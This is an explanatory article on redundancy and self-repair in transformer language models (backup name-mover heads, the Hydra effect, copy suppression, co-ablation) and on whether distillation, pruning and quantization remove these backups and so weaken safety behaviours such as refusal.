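# Redundancy and self-repair as a safety property lost when models are compressed

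## What are redundancy, self-repair and model compression?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers who disable one of its internal parts often find that the model behaves almost as before. This can be due to redundancy, where several parts can support the same behaviour, or self-repair, where the remaining parts change their contributions in a way that offsets the loss. Compression methods make a trained model cheaper to run, usually by shrinking it. Since they remove parts the model can apparently do without, or store them less precisely, they might also remove its spare capacity. Behaviours that keep a model safe, such as refusing to help with a crime, might then become easier to break.

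Compressed models are widely used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Among the most popular models there, quantized ones, which store their numbers less precisely, made up 3.8% of downloads in 2024 and 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. Their attraction is that they need less memory. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the largest Gemma 4 model at 64 gigabytes in its original form and 19.2 after quantization.

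### How a transformer produces a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP layer, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Heads, MLP layers and single MLP neurons all count as components. Every component adds its output to the vector at its position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the final residual stream at a position is a plain sum,

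$$r = \sum_i C^i,$$

where $C^i$ is the output of component $i$ and the token's initial vector counts as one more component.

The model then rescales $r$ and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. Because $r$ is a sum, researchers can work out how much each component adds to a given token's score. This amount is the component's direct effect, which excludes any influence it has through later components.

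Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its main measure was the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of $x$ makes the right token $e^x$ times as likely as the wrong one (Haskins and Adams, 2025, *Distilled Circuits*), so 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

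Researchers use ablation to find out which components matter. They run the model but replace a component's output with zero, an average, or its output on some other text. Using zero is crude, because later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues therefore used averages over sentences with three different names, which keeps information about the grammar but removes information about which name appeared twice.

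They worked back from the logits and isolated a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Some of the heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called the name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output. With the other heads ablated, the circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

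### Redundancy, self-repair and retraining

Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name mover heads at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that do not normally supply the name began to supply it. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. More generally, a backup component contributes little in the intact model and more when another component is disabled.

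Self-repair differs from passive redundancy. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce "Mary", and a researcher ablates one, the other delivers exactly what it did before. In self-repair, a surviving component changes its output within the same run, with the same weights, because the ablation has altered the residual stream that it takes as input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this in a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights, that training sets). When they ablated one attention layer, a later one added more to the score of the answer. Such repair is usually partial, and Rushing and Nanda found that its size varies a great deal from one text to the next.

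Retraining after damage differs from redundancy and self-repair because it changes the weights. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes LLM-Pruner, a method that removed 20% of a model's parameters and kept about 95% of its performance after three hours of light retraining on 50,000 samples. This is evidence that training can rebuild a capability, but it doesn't show whether the damaged model would have compensated without retraining, or whether the rebuilt model could withstand further damage.

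Nor is it enough to count spare parts. Redundancy is functional if the behaviour survives the loss of one component or pathway, and nominal if it does not. Safety engineers know a version of this problem, in which a single event defeats two protections together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, approximates the chance that two barriers both fail as

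$$P \simeq q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances that each fails separately and $q_{cc}$ is the chance of a common cause that disables both. Suppose each barrier fails once in 100 uses and the common cause occurs once in 1,000. Separate failures alone would defeat the pair once in 10,000 uses; with the common cause the figure is about 11 in 10,000. Compression is a plausible common cause in a language model, since it can alter the main components and their backups in one operation.

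### Three ways to compress a model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name. They observed that a teacher's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may see only a tiny chance that a picture of a BMW shows a garbage truck, yet that chance is still many times larger than the chance of a carrot. To give these small probabilities more weight in training, they divided each logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before converting it:

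$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose the teacher's logits for the IOI sentence are 4 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for "them", and ignore all other tokens. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. At $T = 2$ they soften to 74%, 16% and 10%, and the ranking of the wrong answers becomes much more visible. Training then adjusts the student's probabilities $q_i$, computed at the same temperature, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

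$$D_{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two models agree. A student that gives 80%, 10% and 10% has a loss of about 0.02.

The method worked well on a test of handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft outputs, it made 74.

For language models, developers can apply the loss to text that the teacher wrote or to text that the student wrote. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls the second option on-policy distillation. Developers can also match the teacher on only a sample of the candidate tokens at each position; the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling 256. In all these versions the loss compares only outputs, so a student could match its teacher closely on the training text and have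 no backup components. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) note in *UniComp*, a comparison of compression methods, that some methods also compare intermediate representations.

Pruning removes parts of a trained model. The simplest rule sets the weights with the smallest magnitudes to zero. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.83, −0.06, 0.41 and 0.02, and each of its inputs is 1, so its weighted sum is 1.20. Removing the half of the weights closest to zero leaves 0.83 and 0.41, and the sum becomes 1.24. Unstructured pruning can delete single weights anywhere, while structured pruning removes whole heads, neurons or layers. For example, cutting half of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would leave 72. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity deletes two out of every four consecutive weights, a regular pattern that modern graphics chips can exploit.

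Removing a head in this way is equivalent to permanently zero-ablating it. Earlier studies found that many heads can be removed with limited effect on particular tasks, according to *Effective Model Pruning* (2025). The worry about backups is most concrete here, because a backup component contributes little while the model is intact, so a rule that ranks components by that contribution will tend to mark it as expendable.

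Quantization keeps every weight but stores each one less precisely. With 4 bits, a weight can take 16 values, such as −0.7 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. The neuron's weights then become 0.8, −0.1, 0.4 and 0, and the sum falls from 1.20 to 1.10. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains that the rounding error for weights inside the range is at most half a step, which here is 0.05. With 2 bits, only four values cover the same range, so the step grows to 0.5 and the largest error to 0.25. Developers can round a finished model or, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 4, account for the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it.

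OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking both ship with 4-bit weights, but *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that both keep their attention weights at higher precision. The backup components in the IOI circuit are attention heads, so an experiment that quantizes such heads directly may overstate how much compression affects them in models like these.

Developers also often combine the methods by pruning a large model to get a compact student and then distilling the original model into it. Two of the models that von Rad and colleagues tested were made this way, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model pruned to half its size. If such a student lacks backups, the pruning, the distillation or both may be responsible.

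### What counts as a safety behaviour

A safety behaviour here means a tendency that developers train into a model to keep it from causing harm. Google DeepMind, for example, has policies for Gemma 4 meant to prevent hate speech, harassment and instructions for dangerous activities. Von Rad and colleagues score a model's safety on whether it refuses requests for misuse, whether it still refuses under jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal), and whether it answers harmless requests that merely look dangerous. Without the third measure, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

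Refusal is the main example below because researchers have measured it most fully. They can send a model harmful requests and measure the share that receive harmful answers, called the attack success rate. They have also partly located refusal inside models, in directions in the residual stream called refusal directions. Truthfulness and the protection of private data also matter for safety, but von Rad and colleagues score them separately, and findings about refusal may not apply to them.

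### The claim in four links

The idea that compression makes models less safe by removing redundancy depends on four claims. Each needs its own evidence, because one could be true while the next is false.

1. Compression removes backups. Benchmark scores cannot settle this. The loss that appears at a compressed model's output is the damage minus whatever the rest of the network restored, as Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. Haskins and Adams found that distilled students often lean more heavily on fewer components, which is suggestive, but a direct test has to ablate components before and after compression and compare how much the remaining ones make up.

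2. Safety behaviours depended on those backups. The best-known examples of self-repair come from tasks like IOI and the recall of facts, and refusal may work differently. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that whatever redundancy refusal has in ordinary models is not functional. If they are right, compression has little protective redundancy to destroy.

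3. The loss of backups makes safety easier to remove or break. A drop in refusals after compression would not establish this. Pruning may have damaged the main refusal mechanism itself, or retraining on data without refusals may have worn it down. A convincing experiment would change the backups and hold the rest of the model as constant as possible.

4. Developers could keep redundancy on purpose. They might train it into a model, or choose a compression method that spares it. This could be true even if ordinary models have no useful redundancy in refusal, and Coalson and Hong propose a training method for adding some. Whether the added redundancy would survive compression is a further question, which only tests on compressed models can answer.

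## How does self-repair work, and how is it measured?

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any heads, since most types of head in their circuit came in several copies. In the intact model, four of the eight backups already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subject of each clause.

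McGrath and colleagues saw self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the rest learns to work without them. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the compensation.

That model had 32 layers and followed the design of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For every prompt, they ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts. They then compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation.

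For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer changed the output by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect a change at least that large, and probably larger, because later layers that rely on the ablated layer should suffer too. In one example, attention layer 20 compensated for the loss of attention layer 18, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

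Later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit after ablations at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. Attention layers did this by adding more to the logit, and MLP layers by subtracting less. Attention layers accounted for more of the response after early ablations, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers. The response was also most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit of the later compensation to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss was recovered. The slope of the fit was below one for every layer after the thirteenth, so later layers made up for only part of the damage.

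### Measuring the repair

A whole layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead, in several families of models and on ordinary text rather than one narrow task. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect.

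Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and the researcher replaces its output with its output on unrelated text, which has a direct effect near zero. $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is then about −0.5, so the logit would fall by about 0.5 if nothing else in the model changed. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the loss. A negative result for a head that had been helping means that later components contributed less to the logit without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

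The formula covers only what a head adds to the score directly, but some heads matter because later heads depend on them. In the IOI circuit, for example, the heads that steer attention away from "John" affect the score through the name movers. A study of direct effects therefore provides little evidence about whether the model can replace such indirect contributions.

### Four mechanisms

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of how backup heads in GPT-2 small respond to the loss of the name mover heads. When the name movers have already copied "Mary" into the residual stream, the backup heads attend less to "Mary". Without the name movers, this inhibition disappears, so the backup heads attend to the name and copy it themselves.

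It is still unclear what triggers the backup heads. Most of them barely changed when McDougall and colleagues removed an obvious candidate from their input, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". In a related test on Pythia-410M, an open research model, Gupta and colleagues found that ablating the heads that retrieve the answer made the backup heads contribute more, but cutting only the direct connection between the two groups did not. The signal therefore seems to travel at least partly through other components.

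**Release of copy suppression.** Some attention heads lower the logit of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found two in the IOI circuit, and McDougall and colleagues explained the main one as a head that suppresses repetition in general. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components favour a second "love", and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect across ordinary web text.

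In the IOI sentence the name movers favour "Mary", which has also appeared before, so the two heads suppress it. Once a researcher ablates the name movers, there is less to suppress, and "Mary" loses a brake along with its main support. To compare mechanisms, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$, and calculated its share of the repair as

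$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

A head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 counts as much on this measure as one that goes from 0 to 1. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

**Reduced erasure by MLP neurons.** Neurons can also partly cancel an attention head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Under the formula, the 0.7 difference counts as self-repair.

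Rushing and Nanda traced much of this self-repair to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single strongest neuron offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the strong neurons are only part of the explanation.

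**The final normalization.** The rescaling that precedes the logits divides the residual stream by a factor $S$, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Components that favour the right token tend to point the same way, so ablating one usually shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller factor, $S'$, and everything that remains gets larger. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

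$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

If the correct logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.19, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda say that normalization possibly accounts for 30% of the repair of direct effects. They treat this figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. They calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect rather than of the repair, used only the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest, and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Without these steps, extreme values swamped the average.

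The ablation method also affects the result. Replacing a head's output with zero can shorten the vector more than replacing it with its output on other text. Zero-ablating one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

### Why repair is partial and uneven

Averages obscure how much self-repair varies between tokens. Rushing and Nanda saw repair range from almost nothing to more than the head's entire direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, they found no clear relation between the size of the effect and the change in the logit.

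The mechanisms suggest why two prompts that use the same head can get very different amounts of repair. Lifting copy suppression helps only tokens that have already appeared in the text, different neurons erase on different prompts, and the gain from normalization grows with the logit that remains. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single explanation of self-repair was unlikely.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components already push against the signal in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the signal, this opposition also weakens, which looks like repair. On this account, an ablation rarely switches anything on.

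An ordinary ablation cannot test the idea, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually. They asked four chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set the signal in these core neurons to a series of strengths $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. A standby part should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then rise. Instead, the contribution of a typical later component $r$ followed a straight line,

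$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is called a counterweight. Of 81 candidates, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that much self-repair is graded. But the researchers had chosen candidates whose outputs favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components. A straight line also doesn't show whether a component is a useful spare. Suppose the core adds 1.0 to the score and two later components both have a slope of −0.4, but one has an $\text{own}_r$ of 0.5 and the other has an $\text{own}_r$ of zero.

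| Later component | Score with core intact | Score with core signal removed | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $\text{own}_r = 0$ | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.4 |

Both components count as 0.4 of self-repair, but only the first preserves any of the behaviour. It contributes little in the intact model and more after the damage, so it is a backup even though it never switches on. Deleting it would leave the damaged model with none of the behaviour, while deleting the second component would not change how the damaged model behaves. Measured self-repair would drop to zero in both cases, so a fall in measured self-repair after compression is not enough to show that a model has lost a fallback. The experimenter also has to check how much of the behaviour survives.

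Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. They studied a different task and measured a different quantity, so this doesn't contradict the 30% figure.

### Finding dormant backups

Ablating components one at a time misses backups, because the main component still works when its backup is removed. If a model gets its answer from a main head, and a second head supplies the same answer only when the first is missing, ablating the second head alone changes nothing. Ablating a head that is irrelevant to the task also changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a backup head and an irrelevant head can be identical on every score that uses only a component's activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model.

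Their remedy is to measure each candidate twice. Let $S$ now stand for the set of main components. For each candidate $u$, they ablate it once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ removed, and calculate

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits when the model loses $u$ alone, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the further change when it loses $u$ after $S$. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A head scores about zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions. A backup scores high because it matters more after the model loses $S$.

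Gong and colleagues tested this on the IOI circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then ranked the other 141 heads using their score. The ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a random backup ranks above a random non-backup, was 0.941. The best score based only on the intact model reached 0.665, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the best based only on the damaged model reached 0.767. Most of the improvement over the intact-model score therefore came from comparing the two states.

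Several controls support the result. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.40. Holding the final scaling and the model's other normalizations fixed raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983, so the backups are not an artifact of normalization. They also held the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs while the name movers were missing, which stopped those heads from compensating and lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90.

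They also tested whether adding these heads makes the circuit more complete. They measured incompleteness by comparing how far the logit difference falls when the name movers are removed from the full model and from the circuit alone. Adding the eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

The method needs someone to supply the main components first, so it can't be applied to a behaviour that nobody has mapped. It also worked less well as a guide to individual heads elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four types of circuit, the score's rank correlation with directly measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

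### Why does self-repair arise?

Language models are not trained to keep working when an attention head is removed, and in normal use no head is removed. Their spare capacity therefore looks like a waste of parameters, and there are several explanations for why they have it.

One possible explanation for self-repair is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. "The Hydra Effect" found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, although it could still strengthen repair. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training could have a similar effect, because if updates occasionally break a component, a network that can cope with the loss will learn better. They did not test this.

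Self-repair may also be a side effect of something useful. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression makes GPT-2 small less overconfident. Without the direct effect of its main suppressing head, the model became slightly underconfident. Training could favour such a head because it is useful in normal operation, and its response to ablation would be a by-product. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models that had no dropout. They do not claim to know why these heads form, and other possible explanations include suppressing crude copying by earlier layers.

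The broadest proposal is the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer corrects its remaining errors. For example, an early component might signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name would do so and cancel the signal. If that head were missing, the signal would remain and a later head would copy the name instead. Under this hypothesis, self-repair results from how the model normally works.

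Rushing and Nanda tested whether heads signal that a job is done by adding a head's output back into its own input. If they do, the head should then do less. One head in GPT-2 medium did less in proportion to the amount added, but other heads did more. In a second test, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. They also noticed evidence against the hypothesis: some basic types of head, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, do not seem to get repaired. They suggest that some jobs may be too fundamental or too complex for several layers to share.

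Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar corrections without ablating anything. They compared the directions of successive layers' contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undid the work of the one before. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the pattern was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the strength of the next layer's correction, which is how erasure produces self-repair. But the pattern was absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first found backups, so it cannot cause all self-repair.

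Training data may also matter. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) proposes that the Hydra effect arises because the hierarchical structure of language gives a model several overlapping clues to the same answer. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B, and also in small models trained on artificial text with such a structure. It did not appear in a model trained on text generated from short word sequences alone. This is the most direct test of a cause so far because the experimenters controlled the data, but it is unclear how well toy models represent large ones.

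Later training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one name mover head while GPT-2 small received further training on the IOI task. Self-repair of that head grew steadily for a time, then shifted abruptly. The paper's suggested explanation is that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit produced more backups, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

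## Does distillation remove backup components?

The usual distillation loss compares only outputs, so it gives a student little reason to keep its teacher's backup components. (There are exceptions, such as *Circuit Distillation* (2025), which trains chosen student components to match the teacher's.)

"Distilled Circuits" (Haskins and Adams, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether students lose backups. Ablating a single component usually hurt the students much more than their teachers, and Haskins and Adams concluded that one student "lacks backup heads". The experiments do not establish this, because they measured the total damage but not how much of it the remaining components repaired.

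### How the circuits changed

Haskins and Adams compared three teacher models with their students. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and its student DistilGPT2 has 82 million. BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, has 109 million, and DistilBERT has 66 million. The largest pair is Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher and the same number of attention heads per layer.

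The main task was to complete a sequence of numbers scattered through filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The logit difference is the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. It averaged 6.11 in GPT-2 and 3.75 in DistilGPT2, so both could do the task.

To find the circuits, the researchers ablated each attention head and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with its average output on corrupted prompts. They kept the components whose ablation lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. The resulting circuits retained about 80% of the logit difference on their own. Without them, both models gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit than the correct one.

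Three heads in GPT-2's circuit had clear counterparts in DistilGPT2. One detects the numbers, one moves them to the final position, and one computes the next number. The last was more specialized in DistilGPT2. The five tokens it favoured most included the correct number in 97% of prompts, compared with 87% for GPT-2's head, and the previous number in only 4%, compared with 59%.

Other parts merged or disappeared. The student's fifth MLP layer resembled two consecutive MLP layers in the teacher and seemed to do the work of both. An early head that mainly records the preceding number had no counterpart in the student, although removing it from GPT-2 reduced the logit difference by 28%. The student also lacked an MLP layer that had pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last number. GPT-2 did slightly better without that layer, so distillation discards some components that hurt performance.

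There is one possible example of a backup lost in distillation. Haskins and Adams copied activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt to see which heads could restore the right answer. In GPT-2, most of the recovery came from the number-detecting head and a neighbour in the same layer, which they call "likely a backup". In DistilGPT2, most of it came from one head. But this test shows only that the neighbour carries useful information. To show that it is a backup, they would have had to ablate the main head and check whether the neighbour then contributed more.

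### The damage from losing one head

The student depends much more than the teacher on the three heads that survived distillation. The logit figures in this table were converted from the percentages using the two models' average logit differences.

| What the head does | Loss in GPT-2 | Loss in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33% (2.0 logits) | 88% (3.3 logits) |
| Moves them to the final position | 42% (2.5 logits) | 73% (2.7 logits) |
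| Computes the next number | 35% (2.1 logits) | 78% (2.9 logits) |

Part of the contrast is because the student, DistilGPT2, starts with a smaller logit difference. Removing the head that moves the numbers lowers the logit difference by about the same amount in both models, so DistilGPT2 has less left.

The percentages are still good evidence that GPT-2, the teacher, has more redundancy than DistilGPT2 on this task. The three heads work in sequence, so if each were the only way to perform its step, removing any one of them should eliminate nearly all of the logit difference. DistilGPT2 comes fairly close to this, but GPT-2 keeps around 60% of its logit difference each time, so it probably has other ways to reach the answer.

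The percentage loss from ablating a head is weaker evidence about backups, because it can be the same with or without self-repair. Suppose three heads each add 2 to a logit difference of 6. Ablating one reduces the difference by 2, or 33%, without any other head compensating. In a second model, one head supplies all 6, and other heads restore 4 when it is ablated. The loss is again 33%, but only the second model repairs itself. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the ablated head's direct effect, which Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair includes but the percentage loss does not.

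Distillation may also make a model more sensitive to ablation by merging two functions into one component. Ablating the number-detecting head reduced BERT's logit difference by 7% and eliminated DistilBERT's. Haskins and Adams suggest that the DistilBERT head may also encode local context. If so, the ablation removed two functions at once, which would do more damage even if neither model had a backup. However, ablating the last MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 77% in BERT and only 5% in DistilBERT, so the two models seem to perform the task in different ways.

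### Fewer backups or just fewer components?

Haskins and Adams also ablated every attention head and MLP layer separately and averaged the losses. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Teacher and student | Number of components | Mean loss in teacher | Mean loss in student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 156 and 78 | 3.06% (1.71–4.66) | 12.24% (6.45–18.83) | 4.0 |
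| BERT and DistilBERT | 156 and 78 | 6.26% (3.42–9.57) | 16.89% (10.75–23.55) | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B | 1,056 and 528 | 0.84% (0.59–1.16) | 2.20% (1.58–2.93) | 2.6 |

Some of this gap arises because the students have fewer components. If the effects of components add up, a model with 100 equal components loses 1% when one fails, and a model with 50 loses 2%, even if neither has backups. Each student here has exactly half as many components as its teacher, so we would expect it to lose twice as much even if distillation removed no self-repair.

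All the measured ratios exceed 2, but there is only weak evidence that the true ratios do. Doubling the teachers' intervals gives 3.4–9.3 for GPT-2, 6.8–19.1 for BERT and 1.2–2.3 for Llama, and each overlaps the student's interval. The overlap doesn't rule out a true ratio above 2, and the evidence for one is strongest in the GPT-2 pair. The study shows that the average component matters more in a student than in its teacher, but it doesn't clearly show that the component matters more than twice as much.

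Doubling is only a rough benchmark, since effects in a transformer aren't additive. GPT-2's separate losses sum to about 477% of its logit difference because many components depend on one another.

The BERT pair deserves the least weight because DistilBERT could barely do the task. Its logit difference was 0.49 in a sample of 100 prompts and −0.17 in a sample of 384, and a percentage of a number so close to zero is unstable.

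The Llama pair is more convincing, because Minitron did slightly better than its teacher, with a logit difference of 4.87 against 4.18. Haskins and Adams report that 0.95% of the teacher's components and 2.27% of the student's each reduced the logit difference by more than 10% when ablated. That is about 10 components in the teacher and 12 in the student. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the shares were 0.66% and 1.89%, or about 7 and 10 components. So the share of these components more than doubled on both tasks, but their number rose by only about two or three.

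The difference is clearer for severe losses. On the number task, losing a single component reduced performance by at least 20% for two components in the teacher and eight in the student. In both models, these include the first two MLP layers, and losing either one wiped out performance. The student's other six are all in Minitron's last three layers, and losing any one of them reduced performance by between 35% and 81%. No teacher component outside the first two MLP layers caused a loss of more than 20%, so doubling could explain losses of up to about 40%, but five of the six student losses exceed 45%. This is the best evidence in the study that a student concentrates a behaviour in fewer components. It would fit a loss of backups, but also a model that performs the same steps in fewer layers.

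### Why a high alignment score can coexist with fragility

Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams proposed a score for how closely a student's internal workings match its teacher's on a given task. They first calculate each component's influence, which is the loss from ablating it divided by the largest such loss in the same model. They then match every teacher component with the student component whose activations are most similar. The alignment score is

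$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\,\bigl(1-|t_j-u_j|\bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of matched pairs, $s_j$ is the similarity of the activations in pair $j$, and $t_j$ and $u_j$ are the influences of its teacher and student components. For example, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.4 and 0.6 contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the average.

On the number task, the Llama pair scored 0.98, the GPT-2 pair 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89. Minitron can score this high and still be more fragile than its teacher, partly because the score averages over all 1,056 teacher components. Most of these have almost no influence, so they agree with their student counterparts. Ablating one of Minitron's heads lowers performance by 74%, which gives that head an influence of about 0.74. If its counterpart in the teacher had an influence of 0.04, the difference would lower the overall score by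 only about 0.0007.

Dividing by the largest loss can also hide a general increase in fragility. If ablating three components separately lowers a teacher's performance by 10%, 5% and 1%, and its student's by 30%, 15% and 3%, the student is three times as fragile, but the influences are 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in both models.

A high score also does not mean that the student can do the task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.92 on indirect object identification, even though DistilGPT2 tends to choose the wrong name. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77 on the number task.

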